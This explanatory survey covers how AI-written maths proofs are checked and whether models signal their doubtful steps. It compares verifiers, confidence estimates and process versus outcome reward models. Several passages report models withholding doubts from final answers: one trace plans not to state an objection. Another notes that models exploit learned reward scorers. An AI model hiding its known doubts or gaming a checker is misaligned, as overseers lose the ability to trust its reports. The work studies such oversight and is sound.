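In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) set a public test in *First Proof*, releasing ten questions from their own unpublished research. Entrants had about a week before the solutions appeared. The organisers neither enforced rules nor graded answers in this first round, so each entrant had to find its own judges (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the agent with different underlying models and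 asked mathematicians to assess the results. They counted a proof as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions.

| Problem | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No output | No output |

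The headline result was six of ten problems answered, all correctly. But that counts only the better of two attempts at each problem, as chosen by people. On its own, version A was right on four of its six answers and version B on five of six. Choosing between them at random for each problem would have given a correct proof 75% of the time. The team also found the choice hard, guessing before the deadline that version B's proof of problem 7 was wrong, when a closer look afterwards showed that it was correct.

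Version A's failure on problem 7 shows how a flawed proof can pass several checks. The proof claims that if a symmetry pairs up all the points of a space, the space's Euler characteristic, a number that describes its shape, must be even. That is only guaranteed under certain finiteness conditions, which the proof doesn't establish. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the error as "highly concealed". Aletheia's verifier approved the proof. After a final checking prompt, the proof was rated "fixable" and the model rewrote it, but the error remained.

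That final prompt had three possible verdicts: correct, fixable and wrong. Ten of the twelve released answers received "correct", and the experts accepted eight of them. The other two received "fixable", and the experts accepted one. These are too few cases to tell whether "fixable" was a useful warning. The prompt reserved "correct" for flawless proofs, but an answer with that verdict was clearly not guaranteed to be flawless.

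Repeated attempts make it more likely that a verifier will approve a flawed proof. If it wrongly approves 10% of flawed proofs, ten independent flawed attempts have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of producing at least one approval. Aletheia's attempts aren't independent, because the reviser responds to the verifier's criticism, but a similar risk applies. Problem 7 used far more computation than earlier problems, partly because it took more rounds to pass the verifier. An answer that passes after many rounds deserves more suspicion than one that passes at once, but readers can't tell from the answer alone how many rounds it took.

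### The same kind of filter on harder problems

An older version of Aletheia, tested two months earlier in December 2025, was much less reliable. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team ran it on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. The verifier reduced these to 212 candidate solutions. Of these, 12 were too ambiguous to grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

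So the system withheld an answer on about 70% of the problems, and more than two-thirds of the gradable answers it did give were wrong. Frequent abstention doesn't make the remaining answers reliable. Their accuracy depends heavily on what share of the solutions was right before filtering. For example, a hypothetical verifier might approve 90% of right solutions and 24% of wrong ones. If half of all solutions are right, 79% of those it approves will be right. If only 10% are right, the figure falls to 29%, close to the 31.5% in the Erdős run.

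Feng and colleagues attribute the better result on First Proof to improvements in the agent and its underlying models. That may be correct, but the problems also differed. The people who wrote the First Proof questions had already found proofs for all of them, while many of the Erdős problems may have been beyond the system. Six answers per version are also too few for a precise comparison.

The abstention rule lets us compare the results. Releasing a whole set of answers is worthwhile only if there are more than L right answers for every wrong one.

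| Set of answers | Right | Wrong | Worth releasing if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős run, technically correct | 63 | 137 | 0.46 |
| Erdős run, intended question answered | 13 | 187 | 0.07 |
| First Proof, version A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| First Proof, version B | 5 | 1 | 5 |

In the Erdős run, if a right answer to the intended question is worth 14 hours of an expert's time, a wrong one must take up less than about an hour. The team managed this by having mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly reject weak candidates, which left 27 for the experts. The last and slowest step was checking whether each solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question.

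A score for mathematical correctness would not reveal this second kind of failure. Fifty of the Erdős solutions were valid arguments about the wrong question, often because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning. Version B's answer to First Proof problem 5 failed similarly because it used an old definition of a central term. A note at the first step, such as "I take this term in its older sense", would have let an expert catch the mistake before reading further.

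### Publishing every attempt

OpenAI took the opposite approach to First Proof, running an internal model on the ten problems and publishing all ten attempts (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). After hearing from experts, the company judged that at least five (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought the proof of problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Several more were still under review when the company published its account on February 20, 2026.

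The five include problems 4 and 6, on which Aletheia returned nothing, so mathematicians who read only its output would have had no lead on either. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a problem is out of reach for AI. Aletheia may still have been right to abstain, because its own attempts may well have been wrong.

Publishing every proof means that someone has to sort the good ones from the bad. Here people did this, not the model. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry promising strategies, asked it to expand parts of proofs after expert feedback, and chose the best of several attempts on some problems. Aletheia produced its solutions without human help, although people chose between the two versions. The two sets of results therefore can't show whether it is better to abstain or to publish everything.

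A quick verdict on a whole proof, even from experts, can be overturned. OpenAI reversed its view of problem 2. Three experts accepted the proof of problem 8 from Aletheia's version A after a quick look, but a closer reading revealed gaps in important places, and the team downgraded it to inadequate.

### What a refusal saves the reader and what it leaves out

Withholding bad proofs mainly saves time. If an expert needs two days to check a research proof, withholding four bad ones saves eight days. The Erdős run would have been impossible without such filtering, since the team couldn't have read solutions to all 700 problems.

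Abstention makes errors rarer among the answers a model does give, but it doesn't show which of those answers are wrong. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, of which 99 are correct. A mathematician who wants to build on one of the papers still has to check it, because it could be the incorrect one. According to the essay, even 99.999% accuracy would leave the tool unusable.

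That claim is too strong, because under the abstention rule an unchecked result that is 99.999% reliable is worth using unless an error would do more than 99,999 times as much harm as a correct result does good. Few mathematical results carry such stakes, and by the essay's own account, published papers may already be less than 99% reliable. But the point about checking holds for the systems described here, because when one answer in six is wrong, a careful reader has to check every answer.

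A refusal also doesn't show why the system gave no answer. In the First Proof results, "no output" covers both cases where Aletheia wrote "No solution found" and cases where it ran out of time. These call for different responses, because a system that ran out of time might succeed with more of it. On problem 3, version B produced a full candidate solution, but the final checking prompt rejected it as wrong. That prompt requires every such verdict to include an explanation of the fatal flaw. A mathematician working on the problem might have learned something from the failed argument and the explanation, but the results table lists only "no output".

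The released proofs give equally little guidance about which answers to trust. Version A presented both its sound proof of problem 9 and its flawed proof of problem 7 as finished solutions, and it did not mark the claim about Euler characteristics in the proof of problem 7 as doubtful.

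## Do models say which of their own steps are doubtful?

Developers can train models to mark doubtful steps, as Guo and colleagues did with their "uncertain" marker, but a marker that helps to predict a wrong answer may still miss a wrong step. Guo and colleagues present one response as an ideal case for leaving the marker out. Asked which element discovered in 1782 has the symbol Te, the model correctly answers tellurium. But its reasoning also traces the discovery to copper ore from the Ural Mountains, when it came from gold ore in Transylvania, and the model leaves that false step unmarked.

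### Does the wording match internal confidence?

Gani and colleagues at Yale University tested this with their faithfulness score F, where 1 means that the decisiveness of a step's wording exactly matches the model's estimated internal confidence. They tested seven models on five sets of questions: competition maths (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam), legal reasoning (LegalBench) and puzzles about short stories (MuSR).

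They estimated internal confidence in three ways. For the resampling estimate, a small model judges how many of ten continuations, each up to 200 tokens long, agree with the original step. This takes a lot of compute, so they applied it to at most 20 steps per trace.

The token estimate, adapted from a method called DeepConf, takes the five most probable tokens at each position and computes

−(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P₅) / 5.

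The result is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other four are then very unlikely. Gani and colleagues average it over the step, divide by 8 and cap it at 1. The third estimate is the running average from Mao and Venkat's Recurrent Confidence Chain, which uses hidden states to select which token probabilities count.

The table shows results for the two models with full scores on all three estimates. The match scores give equal weight to each part of the confidence range a model uses, so a model can't do well just by being confident on most questions.

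| Model and questions | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Match (running average) | Match (tokens) | Match (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.628 | 0.834 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.063 | 0.680 | 0.760 | 0.785 | 0.651 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, average of five sets | 0.499 | 0.717 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.869 | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.766 | 0.665 |
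| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.112 | 0.545 | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B, average of five sets | 0.585 | 0.628 | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.674 |

These scores can be high even when a model's wording gives no information about which steps it doubts. Suppose the wording always has a decisiveness of 0.7, while the model's internal confidence varies evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. The average gap is then 0.1, so the model scores 0.9.

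The wording also varies only weakly with difficulty. Between AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy drops from 63% to 6%, but its decisiveness drops only from 0.83 to 0.68. Across the whole study, however, estimated internal confidence was higher than decisiveness in 65% of cases by the running average and 54% by the token estimate, while resampling gave an almost even split. A model can therefore sound more certain than its accuracy justifies, yet less certain than its internal confidence would suggest.

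Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with and without reasoning training, using two sets of questions and two of the estimates. The match was worse with the training every time. On science questions, by the running average, it fell from 0.82 to 0.53 for Llama and from 0.88 to 0.64 for Qwen. However, the ordinary Qwen model scored well mainly because it was both decisive (0.96) and internally confident (0.91) almost everywhere, so its score doesn't show that it marked its weak steps.

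Prompts didn't help much either. One prompt described the model as having precise awareness of its own uncertainty and listed phrases for it to use, such as "highly likely" for 0.87 and "about even" for 0.51. This prompt had helped ordinary models in earlier research, but with reasoning models the average match hardly changed by any of the three estimates, even though accuracy often rose. On AIME, for example, DeepSeek-R1-8B went from 63% to 77% correct, while its match as estimated by resampling went from 0.661 to 0.662.

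### What is internal confidence, if the estimates disagree?

In one LegalBench example, QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence overruled an earlier court decision. The average decisiveness of its trace was 0.565. Its internal confidence was 0.676 by the token estimate, 0.726 by the running average and 0.880 by resampling. The wording of the same trace was a fairly good match for internal confidence by the token estimate (0.870) but a poor one by resampling (0.615).

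Resampling measures how reliably a model would take the same step again, and a model can repeat a simple mistake very reliably. In one MuSR puzzle, someone moves a logbook from an aircraft's passenger cabin to the cockpit, and the question is where another character would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps and wrongly answered that the character would look in the cockpit. All its continuations agreed, so resampling gave it a confidence of 1. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps to reach the right answer, the passenger cabin, and scored 0.535.

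The token estimate has a different problem, a partly arbitrary scale. Suppose the model gives one token a 96% probability and the next four 1% each. The formula gives 3.7, which becomes 0.46 after division by 8, but few people would describe a 96% probability as 46% confidence. Gani and colleagues chose 8 to suit the range of values they observed, and a different divisor would change every match score based on this estimate.

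The choice of estimate can change which model looks more honest. DeepSeek-R1-8B has the better average match by the running average and the token estimate, while QwQ-32B has the better one by resampling. Over whole traces, decisiveness correlates at 0.63 with the token estimate but only 0.10 with resampling. These differences make it hard to defend the idea that a model has a single true internal confidence, which its words either reflect or hide. How readily a model produces the next word is a different property from how stable a step is under resampling, and a sentence may reflect only one of them. Anyone claiming that a model hides its doubt should therefore specify which estimate they used.

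### One score for the answer or one for each step

An overseer can avoid this difficulty by checking whether the stated doubt predicts errors. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compares scoring a whole response once with scoring each step separately. When steps are scored separately, the least trusted step sets the score for the response, as in the weakest-step rule.

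They trained a small Llama model on two tasks. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the model wrote a formula at each step and a calculator evaluated it, with about five steps per problem. On CoQA, the model answered an average of 13.5 questions about each text, and later questions often depended on earlier ones. The table gives the AUC-ROC for detecting wrong responses.

| Source of the score | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
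|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Untrained Llama judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Llama model trained to score | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Self-certainty (from token probabilities) | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Classifier reading internal activity | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

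Scoring each step beats giving a single overall score in every comparison on CoQA, but in only three of six on GSM8K. Mavi and colleagues report a relative gain of up to 15%, the untrained Llama judge's result on GSM8K. That understates the gains on CoQA, where self-certainty improved by 62%. But CoQA favours step scoring because each conversation is a series of separate questions, not an argument for one conclusion. The model got 81% of the individual answers right but only 16% of the conversations entirely right, so a single score usually had to cover both right and wrong answers. GSM8K is closer to a chain of reasoning, and whether step scoring wins there depends on the scorer.

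GPT-4.1-mini did much worse on GSM8K when judging step by step, dropping from 0.880 to 0.670, possibly because more scores mean more chances for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly doubts 10% of sound steps, it will doubt at least one step in 41% of sound five-step solutions. A judge that sees the whole solution can also use later steps to make sense of earlier ones. Mavi and colleagues attribute the drop in self-certainty, from 0.649 to 0.395, to the calculator, whose results alter the text and distort the token probabilities.

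In 60 of the 879 GSM8K test cases, the model reached the right answer through faulty steps. In one, it made up ages of 5 and 15 for two people, but the answer was still right because only the sum of their ages mattered. The trained scorer caught 22 of the 60 cases when it scored the whole response and 36 when it scored each step. GPT-4.1-mini caught 30 when it scored the whole response and 18 when it scored each step. The model's own stated confidence caught three when it rated the whole response and none when it rated each step. The model was small, and stronger ones may do better, but here step scores were useful only when they came from something other than the model's own stated confidence.

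### Confidence partway through an answer

Training can improve the confidence scores a model gives its own work. In *Mind the Generation Process*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) present FineCE, a method that teaches a model to state its confidence at any point in an answer. To create the training data, they cut answers short, have the model complete each fragment many times and record the share of completions that reach the right answer.

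In the divisor problem, suppose that four out of ten completions sampled after step 2 factor 2047 and reach the right answer, so the confidence at that point is 0.4. Once the model states in step 3 that 2047 is prime, perhaps one completion in ten corrects the mistake, and the confidence drops to 0.1. The drop would lead a reader to step 3, although each score measures confidence in the final answer, not in the step.

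Han and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024. On GSM8K, the AUC-ROC after the first paragraph was 0.74 for Llama 2 13B, 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5 7B. By the second-to-last paragraph, it had risen to 0.78 and 0.69 for the two Llama models but fallen to 0.65 for Qwen, the same as the best competing method. They report that the scores are already useful about a third of the way through an answer, when there is still time to stop or start again. Discarding answers with low scores raised accuracy on GSM8K by 39.5%, but this is a form of abstention and leaves some questions unanswered. Scores this noisy will also fluctuate for no good reason, so a single drop is only a hint about where the error is.

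FineCE can also use later text to correct an earlier score. It samples several continuations and computes

revised score = α × current score + (1 − α) × average revised score at the next point,

where α sets how much the current score counts. The Recurrent Confidence Chain carries past confidence forwards, whereas this formula carries later confidence back. That suits a model that notices a problem only after it has built on the faulty step.

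### Confidence in single facts

Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether models can locate their doubtful steps in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*. They had models break their evidence into triplets of subject, relation and object, each with its own confidence. In one example, a model is asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. It correctly answers Kurosawa with a confidence of 0.8, but dates his first award to 1980 instead of 1951. That triplet has a confidence of only 0.3, so a reader would know which fact to look up.

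The main test used 1,000 Japanese questions that each require two or three facts. The aim was to find right answers based on wrong evidence, which earlier research had found in 31% of cases. The table gives the AUC-ROC for this task, using the score of the least trusted triplet as the triplet score.

| Model | Lowest triplet score | Score for the answer | Score for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
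| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Ishii and colleagues scored the answers and triplets in this table by sampling ten responses and counting how many contained the same answer or triplet, not by asking the model how confident it was. The chain scores do use stated confidence, so they differ from the triplet scores in both what was scored and how. Comparing triplets with answers is fair because both were scored by resampling, and triplets also beat answers when both used stated confidence. But stated confidence was badly calibrated. For Phi-4, the calibration error for triplets was 0.508 with stated confidence and 0.107 with resampling.

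Compared with asking for an answer alone, asking about the evidence as well cut the answer's calibration error by 26% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Llama 4 Maverick, but raised it by 16% for Phi-4. Asking for step-level doubt can therefore make the final confidence score better calibrated, at least in some models.

Resampling misses errors that the model makes every time. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 wrong triplets with maximum confidence. In 49% of them the model gave a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 for 1871, in 38% it confused similar names or places, and in 10% it copied a detail from the question. A human reader is also likely to overlook these errors, because they look plausible.

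### Do "wait" and "maybe" mean anything?

Reasoning traces are full of doubtful words even when nobody asks for them. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, counted these words in seven models' answers to three sets of multiple-choice questions. They divided hedges, such as "maybe", by signs of checking, such as "let me verify":

ratio = hedges / (checks + 1).

A high ratio suggests that doubts in the model's reasoning went unresolved. The ratio predicted wrong answers with an AUC-ROC of 0.75, about the same as the model's stated confidence, and combining the two gave 0.79.

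Traces without a single hedge were right 96% of the time, but they made up only a quarter of the total. Since overall accuracy was about 80%, traces with at least one hedge were still right about 75% of the time. The absence of hedges is therefore a fairly good sign that an answer is right, but a hedge is only a weak sign that it is wrong. This also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no hedges in 53% of its traces. Gemini 2.5 Flash had none in only seven traces, fewer than 1% of its total, and only four of those seven answers were right. Pandey and colleagues could read only summaries of the reasoning for these two models and Grok 4.1 Fast, and summarising may remove hedges.

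The word "Wait" is a similarly weak signal of a wrong answer. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a model was to start a new paragraph of its trace with a given word. For a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the probability of "Wait" averaged 15.4% in traces that led to right answers and 25.8% in traces that led to wrong ones. If 30% of traces are wrong, seeing "Wait" at the start of a randomly chosen paragraph raises the chance of a wrong answer from 30% to about 42%. Vanhoyweghen (2025) reports in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* that words of confidence are even less informative than words of doubt.

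Part of the effect could come from length, since hard questions lead to long traces with more room for hedges. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controls for this by measuring hedges per thousand characters. The rate was higher in wrong attempts on a set of abstract puzzles, but showed no clear difference on a second task. The rate of self-corrections didn't differ significantly on either task.

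Many of these words are habits from training. Hwang and colleagues found that three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 had nearly the same list of words associated with errors, while three models with the same base but different training had different lists. They also found that correct traces often contain a sudden jump in the probability of the right answer. "Wait" tends to introduce a new idea before the jump, but after it the model has in effect settled on the answer and is only rechecking it.

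Such repeated checking is very common. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined traces from three 32-billion-parameter models. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, and at least half of the proposals before the last one were immediately followed by a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". Despite this apparent second-guessing, about 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer.

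Even so, hesitant words have some connection to confidence. Cheng and colleagues asked the models to rate each proposed answer from 0 to 9 and found a pattern of internal activity that separated high ratings from low ones. Subtracting this pattern made the models 36 to 42 percentage points more likely to continue with a word like "Wait", and adding it made them 22 to 34 points less likely to. A second pattern, which separated final proposals from earlier ones, controlled this backtracking but hardly changed the ratings. Similarly, when Mazzaccara and colleagues strengthened features for uncertain wording, the numerical scores barely changed. Low confidence seems to be one cause of hesitant words, but there are others, so an overseer can't infer from a "Wait" that a step is doubtful.

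Numerical measures of a model's uncertainty may predict wrong answers better than its words do. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked how measured uncertainty changes over a trace and predicted wrong answers with an AUC-ROC of up to 0.807 on maths and logic problems. They reached 0.801 with only the first few hundred tokens. Like most of the word counts, this method predicts whether the answer is wrong but doesn't identify which step went wrong.

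### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

A model can express doubt in its trace but leave it out of the written solution. In the LegalBench example, QwQ-32B's trace included the words "I'm uncertain because the absence of prior case details makes it speculative." The final answer mentioned the missing details but presented its legal explanation as settled. *AbstentionBench* also found that traces expressed more doubt than replies on unanswerable questions. Referees of AI-written proofs have complained that the solutions gloss over the hardest steps.

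Finished answers contain few warnings. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, but hedges were so rare that they separated right from wrong answers with an AUC-ROC of only 0.56. Some questions left out a necessary detail, such as which person or place they were about. Models stated an assumption or pointed out the gap first in only 27 of 471 attempts to answer these questions. Such a note would have helped with the Erdős problems that Aletheia misread. These figures don't show how many of the models noticed the gap while reasoning.

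Tests that plant a false hint in the question give more direct evidence. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a medical question where one model's trace identifies option B as correct, but its reply gives D "as indicated by the provided answer key". In another case, the trace of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B includes the plan "I will not explicitly state 'D is false' in the final reasoning". The model had worked out the objection and left it out of the solution. A false hint puts unusual pressure on a model, so these cases show that such omissions can happen, but not how often they do in ordinary work.

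Doubt can also disappear from the probabilities a model assigns to its answers. A model produces its answer after reading its own trace, so a trace that argues for one conclusion makes the model more likely to give that conclusion, whether or not it is true. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows this in models that answer questions about images. When the researchers had a model reason and answer again with its earlier attempt still in its context, the probability of its answer rose almost to 1 after a single extra round. A final confidence score based on that probability would be close to 1 even if the first attempt had been a guess.

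## What is gained when a separate checker scores every step?

In experiments by Mavi and colleagues, step scores were useful only when they came from a source other than the model's own stated confidence. Developers can get such scores by training a second model to check the first. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, much like a final confidence score. A process reward model scores each step, and its low scores flag steps that may be wrong.

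### How developers train and use the two kinds of checker

An outcome model and a process model can be the same network trained on different labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step of a solution. For the outcome model, every step in a solution got the same label, based only on whether the final answer was right. For the process model, people marked the first major mistake, and the steps before it were labeled correct while that step and all later ones were labeled incorrect.

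The table applies both schemes to the two flawed solutions of the divisor problem, whose right answer is 8.

| Solution | Answer | Outcome labels | Process labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls 2047 prime at step 3 | 4 | All steps incorrect | Steps 1 and 2 correct, the rest incorrect |
| Writes 2047 = 3 × 683 at step 2 | 8 | All steps correct | Step 1 correct, the rest incorrect |

A checker trained on the outcome labels learns to approve the second solution, including its false step. The process labels correctly locate the mistake in both solutions but give no information about the steps after it. Step 5 of the first solution states a true rule about primes but still counts as incorrect.

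Developers most often use a checker to pick the best of many attempts. A model writes, say, 100 solutions, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can also use the score as a reward in training, or withhold any solution that scores too low. To rank whole solutions with a process model, they must first combine its step scores into one number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied the step probabilities to get the chance that every step is right. For their outcome model, they used the prediction after the last token.

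### Three sources of step labels

Human labels are the best but also the most expensive. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 maths problems and released them as the PRM800K dataset. The labellers rated each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as a valid but misleading step. To save labellers' time, the researchers favoured solutions that their best checker so far had rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The checker must have missed at least one mistake in each. In a later simulation, choosing solutions in a similar way required about 2.6 times less data than choosing them at random.

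Labeling steps by sampling continuations, which Han and colleagues also did to train FineCE, is much cheaper because nobody has to read the steps. A step's label can be the share of continuations from that point that reach the known right answer (a soft label), or it can be "correct" if at least one does (a hard label).

But a wrong step can easily pass this test. Suppose a continuation from step 3 of the first solution has a 10% chance of correcting the claim that 2047 is prime and reaching the answer 8. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57%, in which case the hard label marks the false step as correct. The problem is worse in the second solution, because nearly every continuation after 2047 = 3 × 683 will count three different primes and answer 8. The share of successes will be close to 100%, and more samples won't expose the error.

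A correct step can also get the label "incorrect" if all eight continuations from it fail to reach the answer. On a hard problem, a model might succeed only 5% of the time even from a correct step, so all eight would fail with a probability of 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trace the problem to confusing two quantities. Continuations estimate how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given point, whereas a process reward model is supposed to judge whether the step is right. This affects how to combine the scores, because multiplying chances of reaching the right answer counts the same doubt more than once. They found that checkers trained on continuations picked better solutions when they used only the last step's score, while checkers trained on the other two kinds of labels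 did better with the product or the minimum of all the steps' scores.

The third source is a judging model, a general language model prompted to assess each step of a solution. It examines the step itself, as a person would, but it can pass on its blind spots to the checker that learns from it. More recently, some developers have taken step labels from formal verification software, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

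### Early comparisons of process and outcome training

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the word problems in GSM8K. They trained one version on final answers alone and another to imitate complete worked solutions. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and had people check 200 solutions from each system that reached the right answer for faulty steps.

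| Training | How they chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers but different amounts of faulty reasoning. In one example, a man uses six face masks a day and the question is how many he uses in two days. The model trained on final answers wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12. The figures for faulty steps are rough because raters often disagreed. Counting only errors that both raters saw would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting every error that either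 saw would raise it to 31.7%.

In the bottom two rows, the outcome reward model removed faulty reasoning almost as well as the process reward model, even though it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a sound step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally. They warn that this may not hold outside problems like these, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

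Scores from a process reward model can also help a system decide when to withhold its final answer. When the system withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest scores, the error rate among the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Abstaining at this rate cut errors about fivefold for models trained on worked solutions and threefold for the model trained on final answers. Perhaps the checkers could rely more on the steps when they were usually sound.

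Lightman and colleagues used GPT-4 as the base model and the harder problems in MATH, and found a clear advantage for process labels. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, more than the outcome reward model or a majority vote did, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

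The two large checkers were trained on different sets of solutions, so the comparison between them was uneven. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large process model to label data for smaller checkers, so that each kind of label covered the same solutions. The checkers trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. Those trained on the large model's whole-solution labels did better than those trained on labels that only compared the final answer with the key, probably because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

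Because these tests graded only final answers, they show that step labels help a checker find right answers, but not how often the chosen solutions were sound at every step.

### Why some developers dropped step scoring

In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero without any step labels, using fixed rules that checked the final answer and the format of the response. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model solved 77.9% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, and learned to check its own work along the way.

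DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons. A single step in general reasoning is hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. A learned scorer needs repeated retraining, and the model being trained will learn to exploit it. *VeriGate* (2026) still cites this exploitation as a reason not to make such scores the main reward.

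Exploitation is less of a risk when an overseer reads the scores after training, because the model has not been trained against the checker. The first two difficulties remain, especially for reasoning traces full of restarts. They are smaller for a written solution, which usually has an orderly sequence of steps.

DeepSeek's approach also needs an answer that a program can check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that this is possible for maths answers and computer code, but not for many other tasks. It also doesn't work for research proofs, because the question usually states the result to prove. There is no final answer to compare with a key, so a checker has to examine the argument.

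### Can the checkers find the faulty step?

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a checker can locate errors. The checker reads a maths solution and must identify the first wrong step or declare that every step is correct. The test has 3,400 solutions by twelve open models, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the errors. The checker has to find only the first error because later steps are hard to grade. If a solution finds x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still give wrong results.

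Even these experts often disagreed. Three of them reviewed each solution, and the researchers added more until three agreed. If no three out of five agreed, the researchers discarded the solution, which happened with about 30% of the material. Among the remaining flawed solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level set, the first three experts had agreed only 48% of the time. The experts could also consult reference solutions, which an overseer of new research would not have.

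Right answers with wrong steps were far more common on hard problems. They made up 3.5% of right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. This may help explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between the two reward models. On GSM8K, a right answer nearly always comes from sound steps, so outcome labels are almost as good as step labels. The solutions came from 2024 models, and current models may make fewer such errors on the same problems.

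*ProcessBench* scores a checker by combining its accuracy on flawed solutions, a, with its accuracy on sound ones, b:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The F1 score penalises checkers that approve nearly everything. A checker trained on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset whose steps were labelled using continuations, correctly passed 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4% of the flawed ones. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two rates, was 7.7 out of 100.

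Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare the three sources of labels. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each source, then tested it on *ProcessBench* and on picking the best of eight solutions to other maths problems.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answers when picking from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
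| Continuations (their own) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

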